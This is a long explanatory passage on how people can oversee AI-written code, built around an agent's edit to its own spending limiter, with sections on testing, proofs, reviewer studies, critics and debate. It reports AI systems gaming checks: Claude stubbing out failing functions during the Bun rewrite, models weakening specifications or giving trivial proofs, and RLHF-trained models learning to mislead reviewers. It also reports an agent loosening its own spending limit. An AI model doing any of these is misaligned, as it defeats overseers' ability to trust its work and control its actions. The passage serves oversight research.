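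CASCADE's caution makes it miss most mismatches. In a set of 71 mismatched functions and their 71 corrected versions, it found only 15 of the mismatches and raised two false alarms. When only one function in ten was mismatched, which is probably closer to real projects, just 39% of its reports were correct. When asked directly whether code and documentation were consistent, GPT-4.1 mini, the small model CASCADE uses, flagged 67% of the mismatched functions but also 58% of the correct ones. When Kiecker and colleagues asked instead whether there was an inconsistency, these rates fell to 54% and 42%. CASCADE's two false alarms arose because its tests and fresh code were based on the same wrong reading of unclear documentation. The limiter's manual could cause the same problem at a total of 95. At exactly 100, both readings of the manual require a refusal, so CASCADE would have a good chance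 of catching the new code.

All of these comparisons need documentation that did not come from the code. A model asked to document the new limiter might write that it refuses purchases once the total has exceeded the limit. This is accurate, so a mismatch detector would find nothing wrong, and overspending would have become documented behaviour. An owner who reads the description could still realise that they wanted something else. If an AI may edit both the code and the manual, the overseer should keep the old manual and approve changes to its meaning separately. Tests can also inherit mistakes from the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues showing that models write less accurate tests, which find fewer bugs, when their prompt contains incorrect code.

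### Breaking the code to test the tests

An overseer who relies on tests needs to know whether they would detect a fault. Mutation testing checks this by making small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and running the tests on each. A mutant that makes a test fail is "killed", and one that passes every test "survives". Suppose the old limiter has a spending limit of 100 and two tests. It must allow a purchase of 10 when 40 has been spent, and refuse one when 150 has been spent.

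| Mutant of `spent + cost > limit` | With the two tests | After adding tests at 95 (refuse) and 90 (allow) |
|---|---|---|
| `spent + cost < limit` | killed | killed |
| `spent > limit` | survives | killed |
| `spent - cost > limit` | survives | killed |
| `spent + cost >= limit` | survives | killed |

The second mutant is the agent's edit. It would have passed the original two tests, and the surviving mutants show that those tests are incomplete. Two more tests, both for purchases of 10, are enough to kill all four mutants. Some mutants survive every possible test because they behave exactly like the original, as `cost > limit - spent` does at these totals. No method can always identify such mutants.

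Ferris and Bonilla describe how a woman with no formal training in software engineering used a similar method to oversee a healthcare platform that AI agents had built for her. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told them. She had failures recreated to confirm that the relevant tests caught them. Some of her other checks turned out to measure the wrong thing. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so the rate left out checks that never ran.

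Mutation testing doesn't check whether the tests expect the right answers. If a model writes tests based on the new limiter, one of them may require it to allow a purchase of 10 when the total is already 95. Such tests could kill every mutant of the new code and still fail any version that blocks the overspend.

### A rewrite too large to read

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), who directed the work, describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is an interested party. About 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a peak rate of 1,300 lines per minute. A diff was little help in judging the result as a whole, because it contained more than a million added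 lines and the old and new code were in different languages.

Bun's tests were more useful. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests and that he confirmed by hand that they were running. This mattered because Claude had at one point taken an instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the diff and were told to assume it was wrong. One caught code that would have released the same memory twice. Sumner also read much of the new code side by side with the old, and accepted the rewrite once every test passed on every platform.

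Users of Claude Code received the Rust version in June. Willison (2026) checked this by searching his installed copy for readable text and found the label "Bun v1.4.0", although the latest public release was 1.3.14. The label supports Anthropic's account, but it can't establish which source code the binary came from.

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, a Zig `assert` check contained an instruction that updated a list of files. Claude translated the check using Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version that users receive. This also removed the update, which broke some automatic page reloads for users, although everything worked in the developers' own version. Someone comparing the two passages line by line could easily have approved the translation.

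The team then ran 11 rounds of AI security review. Before the rewrite, it was already fuzzing some of Bun's functions, which means feeding them huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It now also fuzzed every parser, the parts that read files and code. About 100 billion runs of the parsers led to around 15 fixes. Fuzzing mainly finds crashes, but the team could also give both versions the same inputs and use the old one as an oracle. This differential testing would probably have quickly found one regression, which made Bun crash on a certain kind of text with an odd number of bytes, where the old version ignored the last byte. Sumner counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes, so the testing would also have flagged improvements, and someone would have had to separate these from the regressions.

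Other regressions would have been much harder to find this way. Claude had set one storage size to 64 instead of 2,048 and noted in a comment that the number was a placeholder. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The two versions would have behaved the same on every smaller project.

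## Formal proofs and what they leave for people to check

Bun's new version passed every test and still contained at least 19 regressions. Tests cover only the inputs they run, whereas a formal proof covers every permitted input. A proof also lets an overseer accept a program without following the argument for it. A proof consists of many small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a rule from a short list. Finding the right steps can take great ingenuity, but checking them is mechanical, so a small program called a proof checker can do it. The checker rejects any proof with a step that breaks the rules, so the overseer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was an AI.

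### Proving the wrong thing about the spending limiter

Take the property "spent never exceeds limit". The total starts at zero, which is within the limit. Now suppose it is within the limit just before some purchase. The old version can do one of two things:

- If spent + cost > limit, it refuses, and the total stays where it was.
- Otherwise it allows the purchase, and the new total is spent + cost, which is at most the limit.

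Either way, the total is still within the limit afterwards, so it stays there however many purchases the agent tries. Checking these two cases replaces a search through 2^96 inputs. The new version has no valid proof of this property, because a purchase of 10 at a total of 95 brings the total to 105, which is over the limit.

The new version does have a similar-sounding property, "spent never exceeds limit by more than one purchase". It allows a purchase only if spent ≤ limit, and adding the cost to both sides gives

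spent + cost ≤ limit + cost.

This proof is correct, and a checker would accept it. But the property it proves permits a purchase of 5,000 when the total is 95, since 5,095 is less than 5,100. An owner who hears that the agent has a formally proved spending limit may well feel reassured anyway.

One way to find out whether a specification is too weak is to try it on deliberately bad programs, much as mutation testing tries out tests on broken code. (The table assumes that no cost is negative.)

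| Program | Never exceeds the limit | Never exceeds it by more than one purchase | Allows every purchase that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old limiter | true | true | true |
| New limiter | false | true | true |
| Refuses everything | true | true | false |
| Allows everything | false | false | true |

Even the property in the first column is too weak by itself, because a program that never buys anything satisfies it. The properties in the first and last columns together single out the old limiter, but then the specification just repeats what is in the code. Formal specifications are more useful when they are much shorter than the program. A fast sorting program may have hundreds of lines, but its specification can be one sentence: "The list comes out in ascending order, with the same items as before."

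### What a valid proof still relies on

An overseer who accepts a proof relies on the specification, the proof checker, a mathematical model of the machine, and the link between the proved program and the running binary.

The checker could have a bug, but it is small enough that different people can write their own and compare the results. A bigger worry is that whoever writes a proof can switch off part of the checking. Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, has a keyword `sorry` that marks a gap to fill later. In Dafny and Verus, two languages for writing programs together with their proofs, a programmer can write `assume(false)`, which makes it possible to prove anything. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (*A benchmark for vericoding*, 2025) had AI models write verified programs and scanned the results for both tricks. They also stopped the models from editing the specification,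 because a model could change it to `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

The model of the machine matters because the proof above treats amounts as ordinary whole numbers. In some languages, a very large sum of 32-bit amounts comes out negative, and the old limiter then allows a purchase it should refuse. The proof is valid, but only for a machine that can store numbers of any size.

The last thing to check is the compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary. A repeatable build can confirm which source code a binary came from, but not that the compiler translated it correctly.

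### Proofs about translations and binaries

An overseer with no specification can ask for a proof that the new version does exactly what the old one did. Chip designers routinely use this method, called equivalence checking, on circuits. For the harmless edit `refuse if cost > limit - spent`, the proof is to subtract `spent` from both sides of the old condition. In ordinary arithmetic, the two versions therefore refuse the same purchases, and if they start with the same total, their totals will always match.

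Equivalence checking suits rewrites that should leave behaviour unchanged. For a deliberate change, somebody must first specify where behaviour may differ. If an AI taught the agent to use gift cards, the owner could require a proof that every purchase without a gift card works as before. Somebody must also specify how far a faster kernel's rounding may deviate from the original's.

Compilers raise the same problem. Ferris and Bonilla compare coding agents with FORTRAN, which in the 1950s replaced much hand-written machine code with automatic translation. As checking every instruction became impractical, engineers turned to test suites, random testing and proofs. They admit that the comparison is limited, because a compiler doesn't have to guess what an unclear request means.

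Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed one of these methods in *Translation validation* (1998). After every run of the compiler, a second tool tries to prove that the output does what the source code specifies, which replaces a single proof that the compiler is always correct. For the limiter, the tool would match places in memory to `spent`, `cost` and `limit`, then prove that the machine code refuses exactly when the source code would. If the compiler had left out the addition, there would be no such proof. Nobody has to trust the compiler, so an AI could do the translating. But the tool will sometimes fail to prove that a correct translation is correct, and someone then has to investigate or translate the code again.

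George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a way to check a program without its source code. The receiver publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends a binary with a proof that it meets the policy. The receiver's software works out from the binary what needs proving, then checks the proof. If somebody tampers with the binary in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still meets the policy. Necula was mainly concerned with basic policies, such as which parts of memory a program may access, but the method would also suit an agent that rewrites itself. Its owner could accept any new limiter that arrives with a valid proof of "spent never exceeds limit", provided the agent can't alter the policy or the checker.

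CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a proof that its translations preserve what a program does. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. CompCert's wrong translations came from its front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time.

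Another of CompCert's faults was in its model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the rule that a certain number in an instruction must be between −32,768 and 32,767, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. A later tool rejected the instruction, so no faulty binary resulted. Yang and colleagues tested the version of CompCert then under development for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations. They found some in every other compiler they tested. The proof was therefore very effective, and the remaining errors were in the parts it did not cover.

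### How well AI writes proofs

Few programs have been proved correct, because writing a proof takes people much longer than writing the program. AI could change this by generating both the program and its proof from a formal specification, which Bursuc and colleagues call "vericoding". They gave nine models thousands of these tasks, allowed five attempts for most tasks, and showed the model any error messages between attempts.

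| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The success rate is higher in Dafny than in Verus, probably partly because the Dafny proofs are easier. Dafny works with whole numbers of any size, whereas a proof in Verus has to account for sums too large for the machine to store. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often.

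Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of the successes by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original, so roughly a quarter of these valid proofs proved something other than what was intended. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions that satisfied it. An AI had translated many of these specifications from another formal language. Turning a sentence like the one in the limiter's manual into a specification is presumably harder.

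The models in that study are now more than a year old, and progress was already fast. On an older set of 782 Dafny tasks, where the program is given and only the proof is missing, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%. The most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents research results by an internal model along with Lean proofs that OpenAI staff helped write.

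On 6 October, OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems to a model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

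The machine-checked proofs are unevenly spread. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field and found only one with a formal verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries about the majority that are unverified.

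### When the explanation and the proof differ

Even a result with a Lean proof can come with an explanation that nobody has checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school exercise. They made the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but justified it with a false factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 the expression is 1, but this factorisation gives −1.) They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof. It returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted, but that proof used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead of the false one in the written argument.

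Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most celebrated proof, its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In one step of the written paper, controlling one function to a given level of detail requires four more levels of information about another. The closest Lean version requires five, so it proves a weaker result by a different route. The three do not claim that the paper is wrong, and one of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

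This is a real loss for mathematicians, who want to learn from the argument. An overseer of software usually only needs to know that the limiter never overspends, not why. But it is dangerous to rely on the AI's summary of what it proved. If the AI says it proved that "the limit is always respected" and the formal statement permits one extra purchase, the proof checker can't detect the mismatch. Someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. If `spent` leaves out orders that haven't shipped yet, the statement can look right and be proved while still permitting an overspend.

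Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than Turing's halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this limit applies to the general problem and doesn't rule out settling the meaning of one sentence in a manual.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, overseers could demand them for more than ordinary software. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put a bound on a probability, for example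 by showing that the chance of harm is less than one in a million. People would not have to understand the AI itself, because a system could produce plans or programs and run only those that pass the verifier.

Guaranteeing that the owner never pays more than the limit would take much more than a proof about the limiter's code. The world model would have to cover shops that add delivery charges later, exchange rates that change overnight and banks that process a payment twice. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs about the physical world will at best apply to rough approximations of it over short periods. He thinks nobody can write down the rules of a human body or a society precisely enough, or measure their present state well enough, to prove that an AI won't harm them.

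Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on approximate models of bridges and aircraft, and that a world model may include estimates of its own uncertainty. This reply works where the relevant science is good and the task is narrow. But the approach was meant for very capable AI, and one of the main fears about such an AI is that it will find an effect the modellers had not thought of. Dickson's objection seems right for those broad guarantees, but it has much less force against proofs about the AI's own code, its permissions or the circuits it runs on, because people built the thing they are modelling.

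### Whether a lay overseer can read the specification

In a language like Dafny, the specification of a purchase might look roughly like this:

```
requires spent <= limit
ensures  spent <= limit
```

The first line states what must be true before the purchase, and the second what must be true after it. Someone who has never programmed could learn to read both lines in a minute. They might not notice that a program could satisfy both by raising `limit` after every overspend. A third line stating that `limit` stays the same would rule that out, but the reader has to realise that it is missing.

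Experiments suggest that people are bad at judging what a formal specification guarantees. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann (2023) gave formal specifications for a robot playing capture the flag to 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants judged whether a robot that obeyed the specification was sure to stay safe and complete its task, and on average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they did worse on faulty ones than on valid ones. Restating the formulas in words made little difference. Familiarity with formal methods affected accuracy, but the people who had it were also especially prone to overconfidence. The specifications used a logic about time, which is harder to read than the two lines above, so lay readers may do better with simpler ones.

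An AI can write the specification for the overseer. Madeline Endres and colleagues (2024) had language models turn programmers' comments into formal conditions on a function's output, and these conditions caught 64 real bugs from past versions of Java projects. The conditions are therefore useful as tests, but one that catches a bug can still be too weak to exclude others. The overseer also has to check whether the AI understood the comment.

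Concrete cases are probably the best way to do this. Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) studied a tool called TiCoder, which shows the user an input with a proposed output and asks whether it is right. Fifteen programmers took part in their user study, and they judged AI-written code more accurately with the tool and found the work less demanding. They were not lay people, but the questions are of a kind that lay people can answer. For the limiter, two would be enough to separate the specifications in the earlier table:

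- With a limit of 100 and 95 already spent, may the agent buy something for 10?
- With nothing spent, may it buy something for 10?

If the owner answers no to the first question, that rules out the specification that permits one extra purchase. A yes to the second rules out a program that refuses everything only if the specification also says which purchases to allow, so the tool would have to add that requirement. A solver could pick such questions automatically by searching for a case where two candidate specifications give different results. This search can't produce a question about anything that all the candidates leave out. If none of them mentions subscriptions, for example, the owner won't be asked whether a monthly renewal counts towards the limit.

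## Experiments on people reviewing code they did not write

A person usually has to read a software change and decide whether to accept it, because few changes come with a proof or a set of well-chosen questions for the owner. Experiments have measured how well people do this, but nearly all used programmers or programming students. An overseer who has never programmed would presumably do worse without help.

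### How many faults reviewers find

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security holes in a small web application that had seven known ones. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, so an overseer can't just trust the reviewer with the longest list.

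In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Larissa Braz and colleagues gave 146 people code with a flaw in how it checked user input. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Some who missed the flaw found it after a warning that the code contained one, but 60 people missed it even then. People can easily confirm a bug that someone points out, as Jan Leike argues, but knowing only that the code contains a bug helps much less. In a later experiment, *Less Is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a checklist made no clear further difference. Even a lay overseer can give an instruction like this, such as asking a reviewer to look for any way the agent could overspend.

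AI models often go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the people who check the answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. In a pilot, such reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so the researchers trained a small model by rewarding it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem.

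After this training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, although the model had barely improved at solving the problems. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

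The same kind of reviewer would approve the new spending limiter, because it fails only close to the limit. The experiment used a small model, now old, and a deliberately crude reward, so its percentages don't carry over to current systems, but the mechanism probably does. If reviewers always check the same few things, training on their approval will produce programs that pass those checks, whether or not the rest works.

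### What people understand of code an AI wrote for them

Reviewers also need to understand the code well enough to know where to look. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people gain this understanding when an AI helps them. They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and what is wrong with faulty ones.

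The researchers calculated that the developers with AI scored 17% lower, though the difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The developers with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that matters most for oversight. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

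How people used the assistant seems to matter too. Four developers who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others who had it write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the questions may not have caused the higher scores.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested people on their own programs instead of a library. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered questions about their code while seeing only the passages included in the questions.

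| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent passages is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this passage for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this passage changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the question about equivalent passages, so agent users could barely recognise their own programs. But the top two rows mostly test memory, and people remember what they have typed. An overseer doesn't need to remember code that is on the screen. The low score on the question about what a passage is for is more worrying. The groups did equally well on the last question, which is the closest to an overseer's job. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people can learn how a website behaves without learning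 its code.

The students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Agent users did about as well as the others. They started from better code but understood it less, and statistically the two effects cancelled out. Agent users who approved changes file by file understood the code better than those who let changes through automatically, but they also knew more about web programming to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

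*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) similarly found that students working on existing code performed better with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, but understood the code no better. After writing something, the students who understood the code best went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the others.

An earlier experiment with real beginners, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no such harm. Those who had used a code generator did no worse when they later worked without it. According to *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), the participants were 69 learners aged ten to seventeen. They had to modify code by hand during the study, which may have kept them thinking about the code.

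*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) offers an explanation for the gap. Programmers who write a change have to understand the code to get the change to work. When an AI's change already passes the tests, nothing forces reviewers to find out whether they understand it. Spinellis adds that people tend to overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism, which psychologists have shown with everyday objects such as can openers. This is an argument by analogy, though, and in the programming experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who said they understood their code less did score lower. An overseer can therefore learn something by asking reviewers how well they understood a change, but the reviewers still need to be tested.

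### Bainbridge's argument about supervisors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they learn how a system behaves mainly by operating it. Failures are unusual, so handling them takes more skill than the routine work did. People are also bad at staying alert when almost nothing goes wrong. Bainbridge warned that the first supervisors of an automated system cope because they used to do the job by hand, and that their successors will never have had that practice.

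The experiment by Shen and Tamkin supports her warning about successors, because people learned less when an AI did the work. It doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of developers, is closer to that question. Developers said that when they program with AI, they less often step through code to see what it does, have less control over its design, and more often lose track of what it is supposed to do. They also said that they find and fix bugs about as much as before. If that is right, they still practise one of the skills needed for supervision. But the survey records their own impressions and can't measure whether they are still as good at debugging.

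Bainbridge suggested that operators should regularly run the system by hand or practise on simulators, although simulators can't cover faults that nobody has anticipated. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a similar classroom exercise, in which students fixed deliberate bugs in AI code. They reported practice in reading, tracing and fixing programs. Changes seeded with faults could give professional reviewers similar practice and measure how many faults they catch. Making people answer for their decisions may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more carefully.

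The agent's owner has no programming skill to lose, so Bainbridge's argument affects the owner indirectly, through the experts the owner asks for help.

### Asking what the program should do

TiCoder put questions about concrete cases to programmers. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built a similar method for people who can't program. They applied it to database queries in a language called SQL. Given a request in English, such as "find the first names of students who have both cat and dog pets", it works as follows:

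1. An AI model writes many candidate queries. The method groups those that give the same results on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 most common groups. A group's share of the sample is its starting probability of being right.
2. The method searches random databases for one on which the likely candidates disagree, then deletes records to make it small enough for a person to check.
3. A person sees the request, the small database and the possible results, and picks the right one.
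4. The method raises the probability of candidates that give this result and lowers the others, then looks for another useful question.

For the pets request, one wrong candidate query collects the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then keeps the names on both lists. Few people would spot the mistake in the code. But in a database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither has both a cat and a dog.

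The update in step 4 uses Bayes' theorem:

new probability ∝ old probability × P(this answer, if the candidate is right)

People make mistakes, so an answer shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out. Zhong and colleagues assumed, when choosing their questions, that a person knows the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two options, such a person is right 85% of the time.

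Suppose an AI proposes three versions of the spending limiter with the starting probabilities below. All three allow a purchase of 10 at a total of 40, so asking the owner about that case would be useless. They disagree about the same purchase at a total of 95, where the versions that allow it have a combined probability of 60%. At a total of 90, the combined probability is 90%, so the owner's answer is easier to predict and would probably reveal less. The method therefore asks about the total of 95 first.

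| Question, with a limit of 100 | Owner's answer | `spent + cost > limit` | `spent > limit` | `spent + cost >= limit` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| You have spent 95; should a purchase of 10 go through? | No | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| You have spent 90; should a purchase of 10 go through? | Yes | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| You have spent 99; should a purchase of 50 go through? | No | 89% | 6% | 5% |

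After three answers, the old limiter has gone from 30% to 89% without the owner reading any code.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method with 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. The students watched a 12-minute video and then answered questions about 240 requests. The databases they saw had about eight records on average. Individual answers were right 72% of the time. Combining them identified the correct query for 75% of the requests, compared with 59% for the AI's most likely query. Database experts who originally wrote queries for the same requests also got 75% right.

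The students and experts tied overall, but the experts did better on easy requests (93% against 83%) and the students did better on hard ones (73% against 63%). Two of the researchers used the same question-asking tool to decide which queries were correct. This might have favoured the method, although they kept the experts' version wherever a request was ambiguous. The students also had help from an AI, while the experts did not. For 12% of the requests, none of the AI's candidates was right, so no answers to the tool's questions could have produced the correct query.

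These participants were real non-programmers, so the study is unusually relevant to lay overseers. They weren't asked to approve or reject changes, so there is no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. The closest equivalent is when wrong answers overturn a correct first guess, and the improvement from 59% to 75% already includes these cases.

Some students lost time on vague requests, such as counting the friends of "Kyle" when two people had that name. They could not find out what the person asking had meant. The owner of a spending agent can resolve this kind of ambiguity by deciding what the limit means. The method is less suited to a faster kernel or a new set of weights, because it requires cases small enough for a person to work out the right answer.

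### AI critics

Another way to help reviewers is to give them a critic, an AI that lists problems in someone else's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had just found it. They used the bugs and descriptions to train CriticGPT, which caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

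CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist than the human reviewers did. When contractors worked with it, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones than it did. The contractors knew how to program, so they could check its claims and reject the false ones. A lay overseer can't check the claims this way, and so can't tell which of the reported bugs are real.

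Even experienced reviewers may rely too much on an AI critic. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review programs with and without an AI's review as a starting point. The experts agreed with most of the AI's points but searched less outside the places it had mentioned. With the AI's review, they found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save time. An overseer could reduce this reliance by having reviewers finish their own search before they see the AI's review.

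Critics have improved a great deal since then, but many newer studies test them without human reviewers. Shen, Zhang and Wang's 2026 test of Claude 5.5 reviewers, for example, shows what the models miss but not whether they help a person decide. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) does involve people, but it relies mainly on students' own reports. The students said that ChatGPT helped them find and explain bugs, but that it could recommend wrong fixes when it lacked information about how the rest of the system worked.

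For a non-expert overseer, the form of the complaint may matter as much as the critic's accuracy. The agent's owner would find it hard to assess the complaint "The limit check omits the pending cost," so the critic should give an example of an overspend that anyone can reproduce.

### Debate and solutions written for checking

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Judges wouldn't have to find a flaw themselves, because the opposing debater has a reason to point it out.

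Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debate helps people answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. These judges were non-experts only because they lacked the text, not because the subject was unfamiliar. Reading a quotation from a program takes training that reading a quotation from a story does not.

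*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on more subjects, including mathematics and coding, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer that might be right or wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed. This gives some reason to expect debate to help an overseer who could follow a code change but hasn't had time to read it, and less reason to expect it to help one who couldn't follow the code anyway.

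These experiments also gave the judge a fixed set of answers, one of them correct. An overseer who reviews a change is usually looking for a fault that may not exist. A debater who has to argue that every change is harmful will attack the harmless ones too. Accuracy at choosing between answers doesn't show how often the overseer would then reject a good change.

Another approach is to train the AI to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with school-level mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded a larger model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with wrong ones when it played a sneaky role. Each round of training made the verifier harder to fool, so the helpful solutions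 had to become clearer.

People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The same training therefore also made the model better at deceiving them, and an overseer can't tell from a clear explanation whether the model is playing the helpful or the sneaky role. The model trained to be clear also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. The evaluators checked arithmetic that many adults could follow, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would make code clear to someone who can't program.

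The evidence about code is only indirect. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, agent users whose programs were shorter and had fewer comments understood them better, but nobody assigned them shorter programs, so other differences could explain this. The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing simple tests wrote less readable programs.

### A map of the program

*Repair as Representational Work* describes an interface that translates generated code back into predictable English, so that users can see what the code is about to do. It also cites a 2024 study which found that showing a program's values as it runs makes AI-written code easier to check.

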